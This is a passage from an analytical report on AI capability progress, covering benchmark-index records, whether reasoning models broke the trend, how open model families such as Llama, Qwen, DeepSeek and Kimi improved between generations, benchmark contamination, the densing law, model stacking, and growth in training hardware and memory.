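| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 | 0.9 |
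| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 | 2.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 | 1.8 |

The two largest rises came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, and o1-preview was 5.8 points above the old record, so the first rise is about 6 points whichever model we use. These two rises are also the only ones in the table for which the 90% intervals of the old and new record holders don't overlap. Every other new record, including those set by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could partly reflect measurement error.

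Short gaps between rival companies' releases can make an ordinary improvement look very fast. For example, o3 also looks unusual if judged by time alone, because it added 2.4 points in 16 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro had added 2.0 points over the previous 104 days, so the two together added 4.4 points in 120 days, which is close to the usual rate.

DeepSeek's public base model gives some insight into where the reasoning jump came from. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025. R1 reuses the V3 base, so nearly all of the 6.6-point rise must come from post-training and R1's longer answers. R1 is an update by the definitions in this report's first section, so a step-change doesn't require a new generation.

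### Whether the trend broke

A large rise could be a one-off, after which progress continues at the old rate. Epoch first tested for a lasting change by fitting the record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025 with one straight line and with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The two-line model scored better even after a penalty for its extra constants, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 in its favor.

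The speed-up is better established than its date. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, while the interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The method also forces the lines to meet, so it can only fit a sudden jump in level as a change in slope, which may begin before the jump.

One data point probably also moved the date earlier. That analysis includes Gemini 1.5 Pro among its records, with a score of 132.3 in May 2024. The 2026 table splits this model into a May version, at 127.2, and a September version, at 132.7. If the earlier analysis gave the September version's score the May date, it placed about 4 points of progress four months too early.

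Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more flexible method, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for each capability measure and checking how well they predicted the next six months. On the capabilities index, a maths index and METR's measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't firmly establish a sharp break.

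Epoch's later fit to the capabilities index puts the one-off part at roughly 4.7 points. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. o1-mini was inside the 90% prediction interval for non-reasoning models, which then reached almost 138. Three months later the upper limit was about 139, and o1 was well above it. Epoch fitted the non-reasoning line to models released up to February 2025, so this isn't quite a forecast from earlier data. Still, the case for a break depends much more on o1 and the models that followed it than on o1-mini.

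No later record has clearly departed from the faster trend. Claude Fable 5 was within a point of the trend line when it came out. It still held the record in mid-August 2026, when it was about 2 points below the line. Globaia reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so it needs confirmation from public results.

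The break may also affect fewer kinds of task than a general index suggests. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

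Higher scores don't always make an obvious difference in everyday use either. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but clearly worth using for long or difficult tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

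## What changed between generations of open models

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, can improve sharply without a new base model. DeepSeek-R1 rose 6.6 points on Epoch's index while reusing V3's base. This doesn't fit well with the common description of progress, in which each family jumps when its developer pretrains a new base model, then improves slowly until the next one. Many developers publish the size, data and design of their base models, so we can check how often that description is right.

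### Llama and Qwen

The next two tables cover the large models in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The scores are the developers' own MMLU results for base models, with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Llama release | Date | Total (active) parameters | Tokens | Main design change | New base? | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | February 2023 | 65B | 1.4T | – | Yes | 63.4 |
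| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70B | 2T | Cheaper attention, longer context | Yes | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70B | Over 15T | Larger vocabulary | Yes | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70B | Over 15T | Much longer context | Unclear | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | Same design, larger | Yes | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 70B | None new | None | No | 79.3 (reused base) |
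| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109B (17B) | About 40T | Mixture of experts, image input | Yes | 79.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400B (17B) | About 22T | Mixture of experts, image input | Yes | 85.5 |

| Qwen release | Date | Total (active) parameters | Tokens | Main design change | New base? | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 72B | 3T | – | Yes | 77.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | February 2024 | 72B | 3T | Minor | Unclear | 77.5 |
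| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72B | 7T | Cheaper attention | Yes | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72B | 18T | Minor | Yes | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235B (22B) | 36T | Mixture of experts | Yes | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | July 2025 | 235B (22B) | Undisclosed | None | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397B (17B) | Undisclosed | Mostly linear attention, more experts | Yes | Undisclosed |

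Nearly every rise in score comes with a new pretraining run, but this is weak support for the claim, because a base model's score can't change until someone trains it further. The other changes made at the same time are more informative.

Llama's largest jump at a fixed size, from 68.9 to 79.5, came with very little redesign. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists the changes in Llama 3 as a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a different setting for encoding token positions, and a memory-saving form of attention at every size, which Llama 2 70B already had. Meta also trained on over seven times as much text, so data probably accounts for most of the gain. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their score rose as Alibaba increased the training data from 3 trillion tokens to 7 trillion and then to 18 trillion.

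A new generation doesn't always bring a large jump. MMLU leaves strong models little room to improve, so the harder MMLU-Pro is a better guide. Qwen2.5-72B gained only 2.5 points on it over Qwen2-72B, from 55.6 to 58.1, despite training on more than twice as much data. Qwen3-235B-A22B gained another 10 points, with twice as much training data as Qwen2.5-72B and over three times as many total parameters.

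### DeepSeek from V3 to V3.2

DeepSeek's releases make it easier to separate the effects of a new base model from those of later training. The table gives MMLU-Pro scores for the base models and GPQA Diamond scores for the finished models at their strongest settings. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The V4 base scores come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and V4-Pro's GPQA score comes from Mint's *DeepSeek is back*. A dash marks a missing score.

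| Release | Date | Total (active) parameters | What DeepSeek changed | New pretraining run? | MMLU-Pro, base | GPQA, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T tokens | Yes | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 671B (37B) | Post-training for reasoning | No | – | 71.5 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 671B (37B) | More post-training | No | – | 81.0 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 671B (37B) | 0.84T tokens of continued training for long contexts, then new post-training | No | – | 80.1 |
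| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 671B (37B) | Sparse attention, added over about 0.95T tokens | No | – | 79.9 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671B (37B) | More reinforcement learning | No | 65.5 | 82.4 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284B (13B) | 32T tokens, new design | Yes | 68.3 | – |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T (49B) | 33T tokens, new design | Yes | 73.5 | 90.1 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552B (8B or 16B) | 45T tokens of text and images, another new design | Yes | 74.1 | – |

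The two R1 releases raised the GPQA score from 59.1 to 81.0 in five months through post-training alone. R1-Zero had already made a large gain on AIME in the same way.

V3.2-Exp was close to a controlled test of a new attention mechanism. In ordinary attention, every token can draw on all the earlier ones. DeepSeek added a small component that scores the earlier tokens so that the model uses only the 2,048 most relevant. The team continued training the existing model to work this way, then repeated the post-training used for the previous release, V3.1-Terminus. Scores went from 80.7 to 79.9 on GPQA and from 88.4 to 89.3 on AIME 2025, and stayed at 85.0 on MMLU-Pro. The change greatly reduced the computation needed to process long texts but left ability about the same.

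The final V3.2 kept the sparse attention and received far more reinforcement learning, which used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Its AIME score rose to 93.1. The base model hardly improved over the year. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by about one point and its MMLU score rose from 87.1 to 87.8, although DeepSeek may have changed its internal tests slightly between the two reports.

On GPQA, three-quarters of the gain from V3 to V4-Pro came before V4. Scores close to 100% have less room to rise, so the share of wrong answers is a fairer comparison. That share fell by 57% over the 11 months of the V3 generation and by 44% in the next five months, when V4-Pro arrived. Progress was somewhat faster across the change of generation, but it does not look slow during the V3 updates.

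V4's jump was larger on another test, GDPval-AA, which compares models on office work. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that V4-Pro scored about 355 Elo points above V3.2, which under the Elo formula means winning about 89% of comparisons. But V4-Pro was only 19 points ahead of GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 70 ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, both much smaller models. Part of DeepSeek's jump was catching up with competitors that had updated their models more recently.

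### What new data and design did without more size

The most useful comparison in the V4 report is between V4-Flash and V3.2, because V4-Flash has fewer parameters. DeepSeek tested the base models with the same software and settings.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
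| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| BigCodeBench (programs using libraries) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of all 24 tests, lost on six and roughly tied on one. It has about a third of V3.2's active parameters and 42% of its total parameters. By the 6ND count, its pretraining also took about a quarter less compute than V3's, because its smaller size more than offset the extra tokens. Most of the gains were a few points, and the 7-point loss on BigCodeBench was larger than any gain.

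More tokens alone don't seem to explain this. The Chinchilla law covers dense models, so it is only a rough guide to mixture-of-experts models. With the 2024 constants, it predicts that increasing the training data from 14.8 trillion to 32 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.008 nats. Cutting active parameters from 37 billion to 13 billion raises the loss by 0.045 nats, or by 0.013 if we count total parameters instead. V4-Flash should have been slightly worse than V3.2 by either count, so better data, design or training methods must have made up the difference.

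The V4 report doesn't measure these separately. V4's most complicated change, a new attention system, mainly reduces compute and memory use. Some layers merge the stored information for every 4 tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's compute for each new token and 7% of its memory for stored context. Other changes target quality more directly. The layers have parallel connections like those in the Hyperloop models, and a newer training method called Muon updates most of the parameters. DeepSeek also filtered out template-based web pages and added more scientific papers and multilingual text.

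V4-Pro was larger than V4-Flash but had nearly the same data and design. It took almost four times as much pretraining compute and scored 5 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but 25 points higher on SimpleQA Verified. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store. However, V3.2 scored slightly lower than V4-Flash on SimpleQA Verified despite having over twice as many parameters. Presumably it had not filled its capacity, perhaps because rare facts appeared too few times during its training.

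We can't credit the finished V4 models' improvement to their bases alone, because DeepSeek also changed how it trained them from those bases. For V3.2, it used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mix of tasks. For V4, it trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate all of them. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how V3.2's base would have done with the new method.

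### A new generation called V4.1

DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, although the name suggests an update. DeepSeek (2026) calls it the smallest model in a new architecture family. Its 40 layers are split into two halves. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first half, which uses 8 billion active parameters, while each generated token passes through both halves, which use 16 billion in total. The main network has 552 billion parameters, and lookup tables hold another 196 billion, of which the model reads only a few entries per token.

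V4.1-Flash's base model is roughly as good as V4-Pro's, with about a third of the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the two as fully on par, which seems generous, since V4.1-Flash scored lower on 12 of 16 text tests. Most of the differences were small, but it was 13 points behind on obscure facts and 6 behind on long documents. Training it took less than half as much compute as training V4-Pro, assuming every training token used 16 billion parameters.

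DeepSeek credits better data for much of the improvement. It removed machine-written text that mostly reworded existing information, because it regards such text as hidden repetition that can do harm over a long training run. DeepSeek also measured how well the base models predicted private text, including internal documents and unpublished code. V4.1-Flash beat both V4 models on every set, improving on V4-Pro by 5% to 10%. This is better evidence than another public test because the text is unlikely to have been in the training data, but DeepSeek chose the text to resemble its own work.

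According to the report, DeepSeek used more tasks and more reinforcement learning in post-training, but no new algorithms. The company then began replacing V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, citing tests by several unnamed outside parties. Franzen (2026), writing for the news site VentureBeat, found that early outside evidence pointed to better value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. V4 came 16 months after V3, and V4.1 came five months after V4. The change from V4 to V4.1 seems to have improved cost more than DeepSeek's best available performance.

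### Models of the same size

The flagship models grew over time, so their scores reflect size as well as other changes. The next table therefore compares base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It ends with three models released after Llama 3, two of them by research groups that publish their training data.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | February 2023 | 1T | 35.1 |
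| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2T | 45.3 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Undisclosed | 60.1 |
| Gemma 7B | February 2024 | 6T | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | Over 15T | 66.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | June 2024 | 7T | 70.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 8T | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 18T | 74.2 |
| Apertus 8B | September 2025 | 15T | 65.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | November 2025 | 6T | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 36T | 76.9 |

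Gemma 2 9B is Google's latest Gemma model in this size range, because Gemma 3 comes in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5-9B but has not said how much text it trained the model on.

The score more than doubled in just over two years while the size stayed roughly the same. More text alone can't explain this gain. With the 2024 Chinchilla constants, going from 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.06 nats. Token counts also don't reliably predict which model scores higher. Qwen2-7B beat Llama 3 8B with less than half as many tokens, and Olmo 3 7B matched Llama 3 8B with about 40% as many.

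Part of the early rise comes from the test. Random guessing scores 25%, so Llama 1 7B was 10 points above chance, near the start of the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Later gains were much smaller. Qwen3-8B was trained on twice as much data as Qwen2.5-7B and scored 2.7 points higher.

The newest models in the table, Apertus and Olmo 3, scored 7 to 9 points lower than the older Qwen2.5-7B. Their developers accepted restrictions on training data that commercial teams may not have accepted, and Olmo 3 was trained on a third as many tokens as Qwen2.5-7B. At a given size, a model's score depends heavily on the training data its developer chose, so a later release isn't necessarily better.

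### Test questions and practice for the test

Some of that choice may concern the tests. Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a maths test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model never did so on problems published after its release. This is strong evidence that it had seen much of the test, but doesn't show how much this raised its score.

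Practice on similar material is harder to detect and isn't cheating. For example, some of the MMLU gain from Olmo 3's mid-training probably came from familiarity with the question format.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried to remove the effect of practice by fine-tuning older and newer models on the same material for each test. Among models with similar pretraining compute, the newer ones' advantage then largely disappeared. The models they tested predate Qwen3 and V4, and fine-tuning could conceal some real differences, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a same-size model's whole gain on MMLU would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

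Newer releases raise similar doubts. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but fell well behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. The article suggests that training on a stronger model's outputs could explain the gap. Training aimed at the popular benchmarks could also explain it.

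### The densing law

The same-size comparison can be turned into a rate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters/actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark score. To estimate it, Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models, fitted one curve from size to loss and another from loss to score, and used the two curves in reverse to convert a score into a size. A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count, so an 8-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 24-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The researchers found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months.

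The developers' own scores give similar rates in some cases. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 on MMLU in July 2023, and Qwen2-7B passed that score 11 months later with about 7.6 billion parameters. That is a ninefold reduction, or a halving every 3.3 months. The rate was slower after that. A year passed before Qwen3-14B beat Llama 3 70B with slightly more than a fifth as many parameters, which is a halving every five and a half months. These two hand-picked pairs don't refute the law, but they show how much the rate depends on the starting point.

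The law describes capability per parameter, not per unit of training compute, and developers can raise density just by training a small model for longer. Qwen2-7B was trained on 3.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2 70B, so its training took about 38% as much compute even though it had one-ninth as many parameters. That 2.6-fold reduction in 11 months equals a halving about every eight months, the same as Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. Measured in doublings, more than half of the apparent gain in density came from the extra tokens.

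The reference curves are another weakness, because they have to be extended from small models to effective sizes of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Any contamination in the benchmarks also distorts density, and the result depends on the choice of test. On MMLU-Pro, V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro with 2.9 times fewer parameters (2.1 if we count the lookup tables), about what the law would predict after five months, but it was far behind on obscure facts. V4-Pro's size is therefore still useful to someone who needs those facts, although the MMLU-Pro result alone would suggest that it had become unnecessary.

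The number of parameters needed for a fixed level of knowledge can't keep falling forever, because a model has to store its facts in its parameters. The number needed for reasoning might fall for longer, because a small model can generate more tokens for each answer. The most useful reading of the law seems to be that a given benchmark score keeps needing fewer parameters, but a model of fixed size doesn't gain every ability at the same rate.

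### Llama 3.3 and Llama 4

Two Llama releases contradict the usual description. Llama 3.3 70B was an update but brought a large gain, and Llama 4 was a new generation but disappointed.

Meta made Llama 3.3 by giving the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base new post-training. The table compares the finished models, using Meta's scores.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
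| MATH | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |

In maths and in following instructions, the update overtook a model nearly six times its size. It closed only about a third of the gap on MMLU-Pro, and its score on the original MMLU didn't change. The gains were largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, as with R1.

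Llama 4 replaced Meta's dense design with a mixture of experts and was trained on images from the start of pretraining. Its base models were far more efficient than those of Llama 3.1. Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters, scored 85.5 on MMLU, against 85.2 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. By the 6ND estimate, Maverick's own pretraining took about 6% as much compute. This understates the total compute, because Maverick also learned from Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta never released.

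Users had expected a better model as well as a cheaper one. Maverick's base model scored 62.9 on MMLU-Pro, below the 64.4 of DeepSeek-V3, which was released four months earlier. Meta had also advertised a very high rank on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, but an experimental version adjusted for conversation had earned that rank. The downloadable version came 32nd. The experimental version was another case of post-training making a model look like a bigger improvement than its base supported.

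Llama 4 therefore brought a jump in efficiency but not much improvement in the best score. Llama 3.3, an update, seems to have given users a more noticeable improvement than the new generation did.

### Recent Kimi, GLM and Qwen releases

Moonshot's Kimi family fits the usual description more closely. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Four months later, K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built on K2, reached 71.3%, according to t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Some of that gain came from letting the model work longer on each task.

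The next release, K2.5, fits neither category well. Moonshot started from K2's base but trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens, nearly as many as in K2's original training. This gave K2.5 a substantially new base with the same language-model architecture. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team mixed images and text early in this training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) dates K2.5 to January 2026, K2.6 to April and K3 to July.

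K3 changed the model's size, design, data and training methods at once. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that K2 used ordinary attention in every layer. In K3, 69 of 93 layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer compares the memory's contents with the new information and stores only the correction. Moonshot estimates in its launch post that the new design, data and training methods together give about 2.5 times as much capability for the same compute.

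Outside evidence supports part of this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet, the similar method in Qwen3-Next, with Kimi's version lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points. The drop in loss is larger than the Chinchilla fits predict from doubling the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model beyond 15 trillion tokens. But the tests compared two kinds of compressed memory, so they don't show how much K3 gained over K2's ordinary attention.

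The update that followed K3 was a smaller but still useful improvement. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot used much more post-training compute on K3 and raised its score on an in-house test of long coding tasks modestly, from 55.95% to 61.2%, in three months. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a much larger gain on a test of invented answers, where the error rate fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, but adds that nobody had independently checked Moonshot's figures.

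Z.ai's GLM models also show that a new generation from another developer doesn't quickly make an older family obsolete. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new open model with 375 billion parameters, shows GLM-5.2 scoring higher than the new model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests the use of a computer through typed commands. GLM-5.2 was also far ahead of every other open model in the comparison on CritPt, which tests research-level physics. K2-Horizon's developers had no reason to favour a competitor, so these results are more convincing than a company's account of its own model.

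Qwen's latest releases can't settle the question because Alibaba has published too little about them. An earlier update, Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, shows why those details matter. It has the same size and design as the original, but its score without extended reasoning rose from 62.9 to 77.5 on GPQA and from 12.2 to 54.3 on the factual test SimpleQA. R1's post-training had added no such knowledge. Alibaba may have continued pretraining or trained on material very close to the test, but we can't tell which.

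Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026 without benchmark results, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that the model still had no technical report on arXiv by November. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, isn't open, although Alibaba plans to release smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

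The claim that open model families improve in a jump and are then optimised holds for base models, especially for their factual knowledge, which rarely improves much without new pretraining or more parameters. For finished models, it is only a loose tendency. R1, R1-0528 and Llama 3.3 brought large gains without new pretraining, while Qwen2.5, Llama 4 and V4.1-Flash were new generations that mainly used more data or fewer active parameters to reach similar performance. A developer's version number is a poor guide to which kind of release to expect.

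## Why new generations arrive as jumps

When Moonshot moved from K2 to K3, it changed the model's size, design, data and training methods in one release, although users would presumably have liked to get each improvement as soon as it was ready. Improvements arrive together partly for technical reasons, because a trained model is hard to rebuild and the hardware for a larger one arrives in steps. Developers also choose which changes to test together and when to release the result. New training methods cause further jumps, sometimes without a new base model.

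### Rebuilding a trained model

A developer can build a larger model from a trained one instead of starting again. In stacking, the developer copies the trained model's layers and puts the copies on top, so that 30 layers become 60. Another method duplicates the units inside each layer and scales down their outputs, so that the wider network at first makes the same predictions as the old one. In both cases, the developer then trains the larger model further.

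Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how well this works. They pretrained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They then either enlarged the models and continued with the same text, or kept the size and continued with code or mathematics. Across more than 450 runs, this formula described the final loss:

L(D1, D2) = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × ln D1) + E

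D1 is the number of tokens in the first stage of training, and D2 is the number in the second. A longer first stage gives the second stage a better start, through the factor D1^(−α1). It also brings the exponent on D2 closer to zero, so each further doubling of second-stage data helps less. When Liew and Kato left out this interaction by setting α3 to zero, the formula's typical error on stacked models nearly tripled.

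For stacked models, the published constants are α2 = 0.119 and α3 = 0.003. With these values, the size of the exponent on D2 is 0.043 if the first stage had 100 billion tokens and 0.029, about a third lower, if it had 10 trillion. For continued training on code, where the model keeps its size, the same increase in first-stage tokens lowers the exponent by only about 5%. Adding parameters late therefore seems harder than adding data late. This fits with K2.5, which Moonshot made by training K2's base on another 15 trillion tokens.

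Liew and Kato also worked out when a developer should train a new model from scratch instead of enlarging an old one. They defined D* as the number of tokens at which two models of the same final size would perform equally well. One is trained from scratch on D* tokens. The other is trained at half the size on D* tokens, doubled by stacking, and trained on D* more. Below D*, the stacked model is better. Above it, the developer would do better to start again, even though the smaller model has already been trained. Extrapolated to a model with 100 billion parameters, D* is about 13 trillion tokens. Their approximate formula gives over 40 trillion for 10 billion parameters and about 3 trillion for a trillion parameters. Since DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, stacking looks like a poor way to build a model of that kind.

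The 13 trillion figure is very uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had about a billion parameters. The fitted constants also give an odd result. At 100 billion parameters with unlimited data, the loss would approach about 0.3 nats for the stacked model and 0.7 for the one trained from scratch, although the two networks have the same size and design.

The formula also predicts that, with enough second-stage data, a base with less pretraining should produce the better stacked model. The experiments didn't confirm this. Liew and Kato grew models from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters and trained them on up to 258 billion more tokens. The base with the longest pretraining still gave the lowest loss, 2.162, only slightly below the 2.166 from the base with the shortest.

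It is also unclear why reuse becomes less effective. Models with more pretraining had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests that they had settled in a steeper region where further changes are harder to make. This resembles the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Other possible signs, such as parameter size, showed no clear trend.

Parameters are hard to reuse in a larger model, which gives developers a good reason to save increases in size for a new pretraining run. This is a weaker reason to delay other design changes. DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model with less than a trillion tokens of further training, so at least some parts of the architecture can change within a generation.

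### Larger training systems

A new pretraining run also lets a developer use hardware that didn't exist during the last one. The table gives rough peak speeds, in 16-bit arithmetic, for some of the largest training systems from three different years.

| Year | System | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 25,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10^18 |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 |
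| 2026 | About 400,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1 × 10^21 |

The speed rose more than tenfold from 2022 to 2024 and about tenfold from 2024 to 2026. The GPT-4 figure matches leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article also gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI likewise puts the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into H100s by peak performance. The 2026 figure is for Abilene at full size. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and projected a million for November.

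The steps in the table are large partly because its entries are two years apart. In Epoch AI's record of the largest single site, capacity went from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, 300,000 in June, 470,000 in December and 760,000 in May 2026. That is a doubling about every seven months, or roughly elevenfold in two years, which agrees with the table. But capacity grew in eight separate increases, most of them much smaller than a doubling. If model capability followed the largest available system, the frontier would improve in many small steps.

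An individual company's computing capacity can still grow in larger steps. Abilene had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, twice as many in December and four times as many the following May. A company also needs chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000. Such a run would probably have used about half the company's chips for three months. He also pointed out that releasing a model with 100 times the training compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic.

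These capacity figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2, in Memphis, second at 946. Epoch AI's dataset page puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. According to the ranking, its figures are within a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases, and one site may run many jobs at once, so its capacity is only an upper limit on what a training run there could use.

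### Memory for serving a larger model

Memory has increased in a much clearer step. A model that is too large for one group of tightly linked chips has to run across several, which usually makes its answers slower or more expensive. The last column of the table shows how many parameters fit if each takes one byte and half the memory is kept for users' text.

| System | Linked chips | Memory | Parameters that fit in half of it |
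|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 terabytes | 0.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 terabytes | 0.6 trillion |
| B200 server | 8 | 1.5 terabytes | 0.8 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.7 terabytes | 7 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 terabytes | 10 trillion |

Moving from an eight-chip B200 server to a GB200 rack gave developers about nine times as much linked memory, although both use the same generation of chip. The extra memory matters for training as well as for serving users, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many answers. In 2024, a developer might have had enough compute to pretrain a model with several trillion parameters, but running it for millions of users, or training it to reason, would have been slow and expensive.

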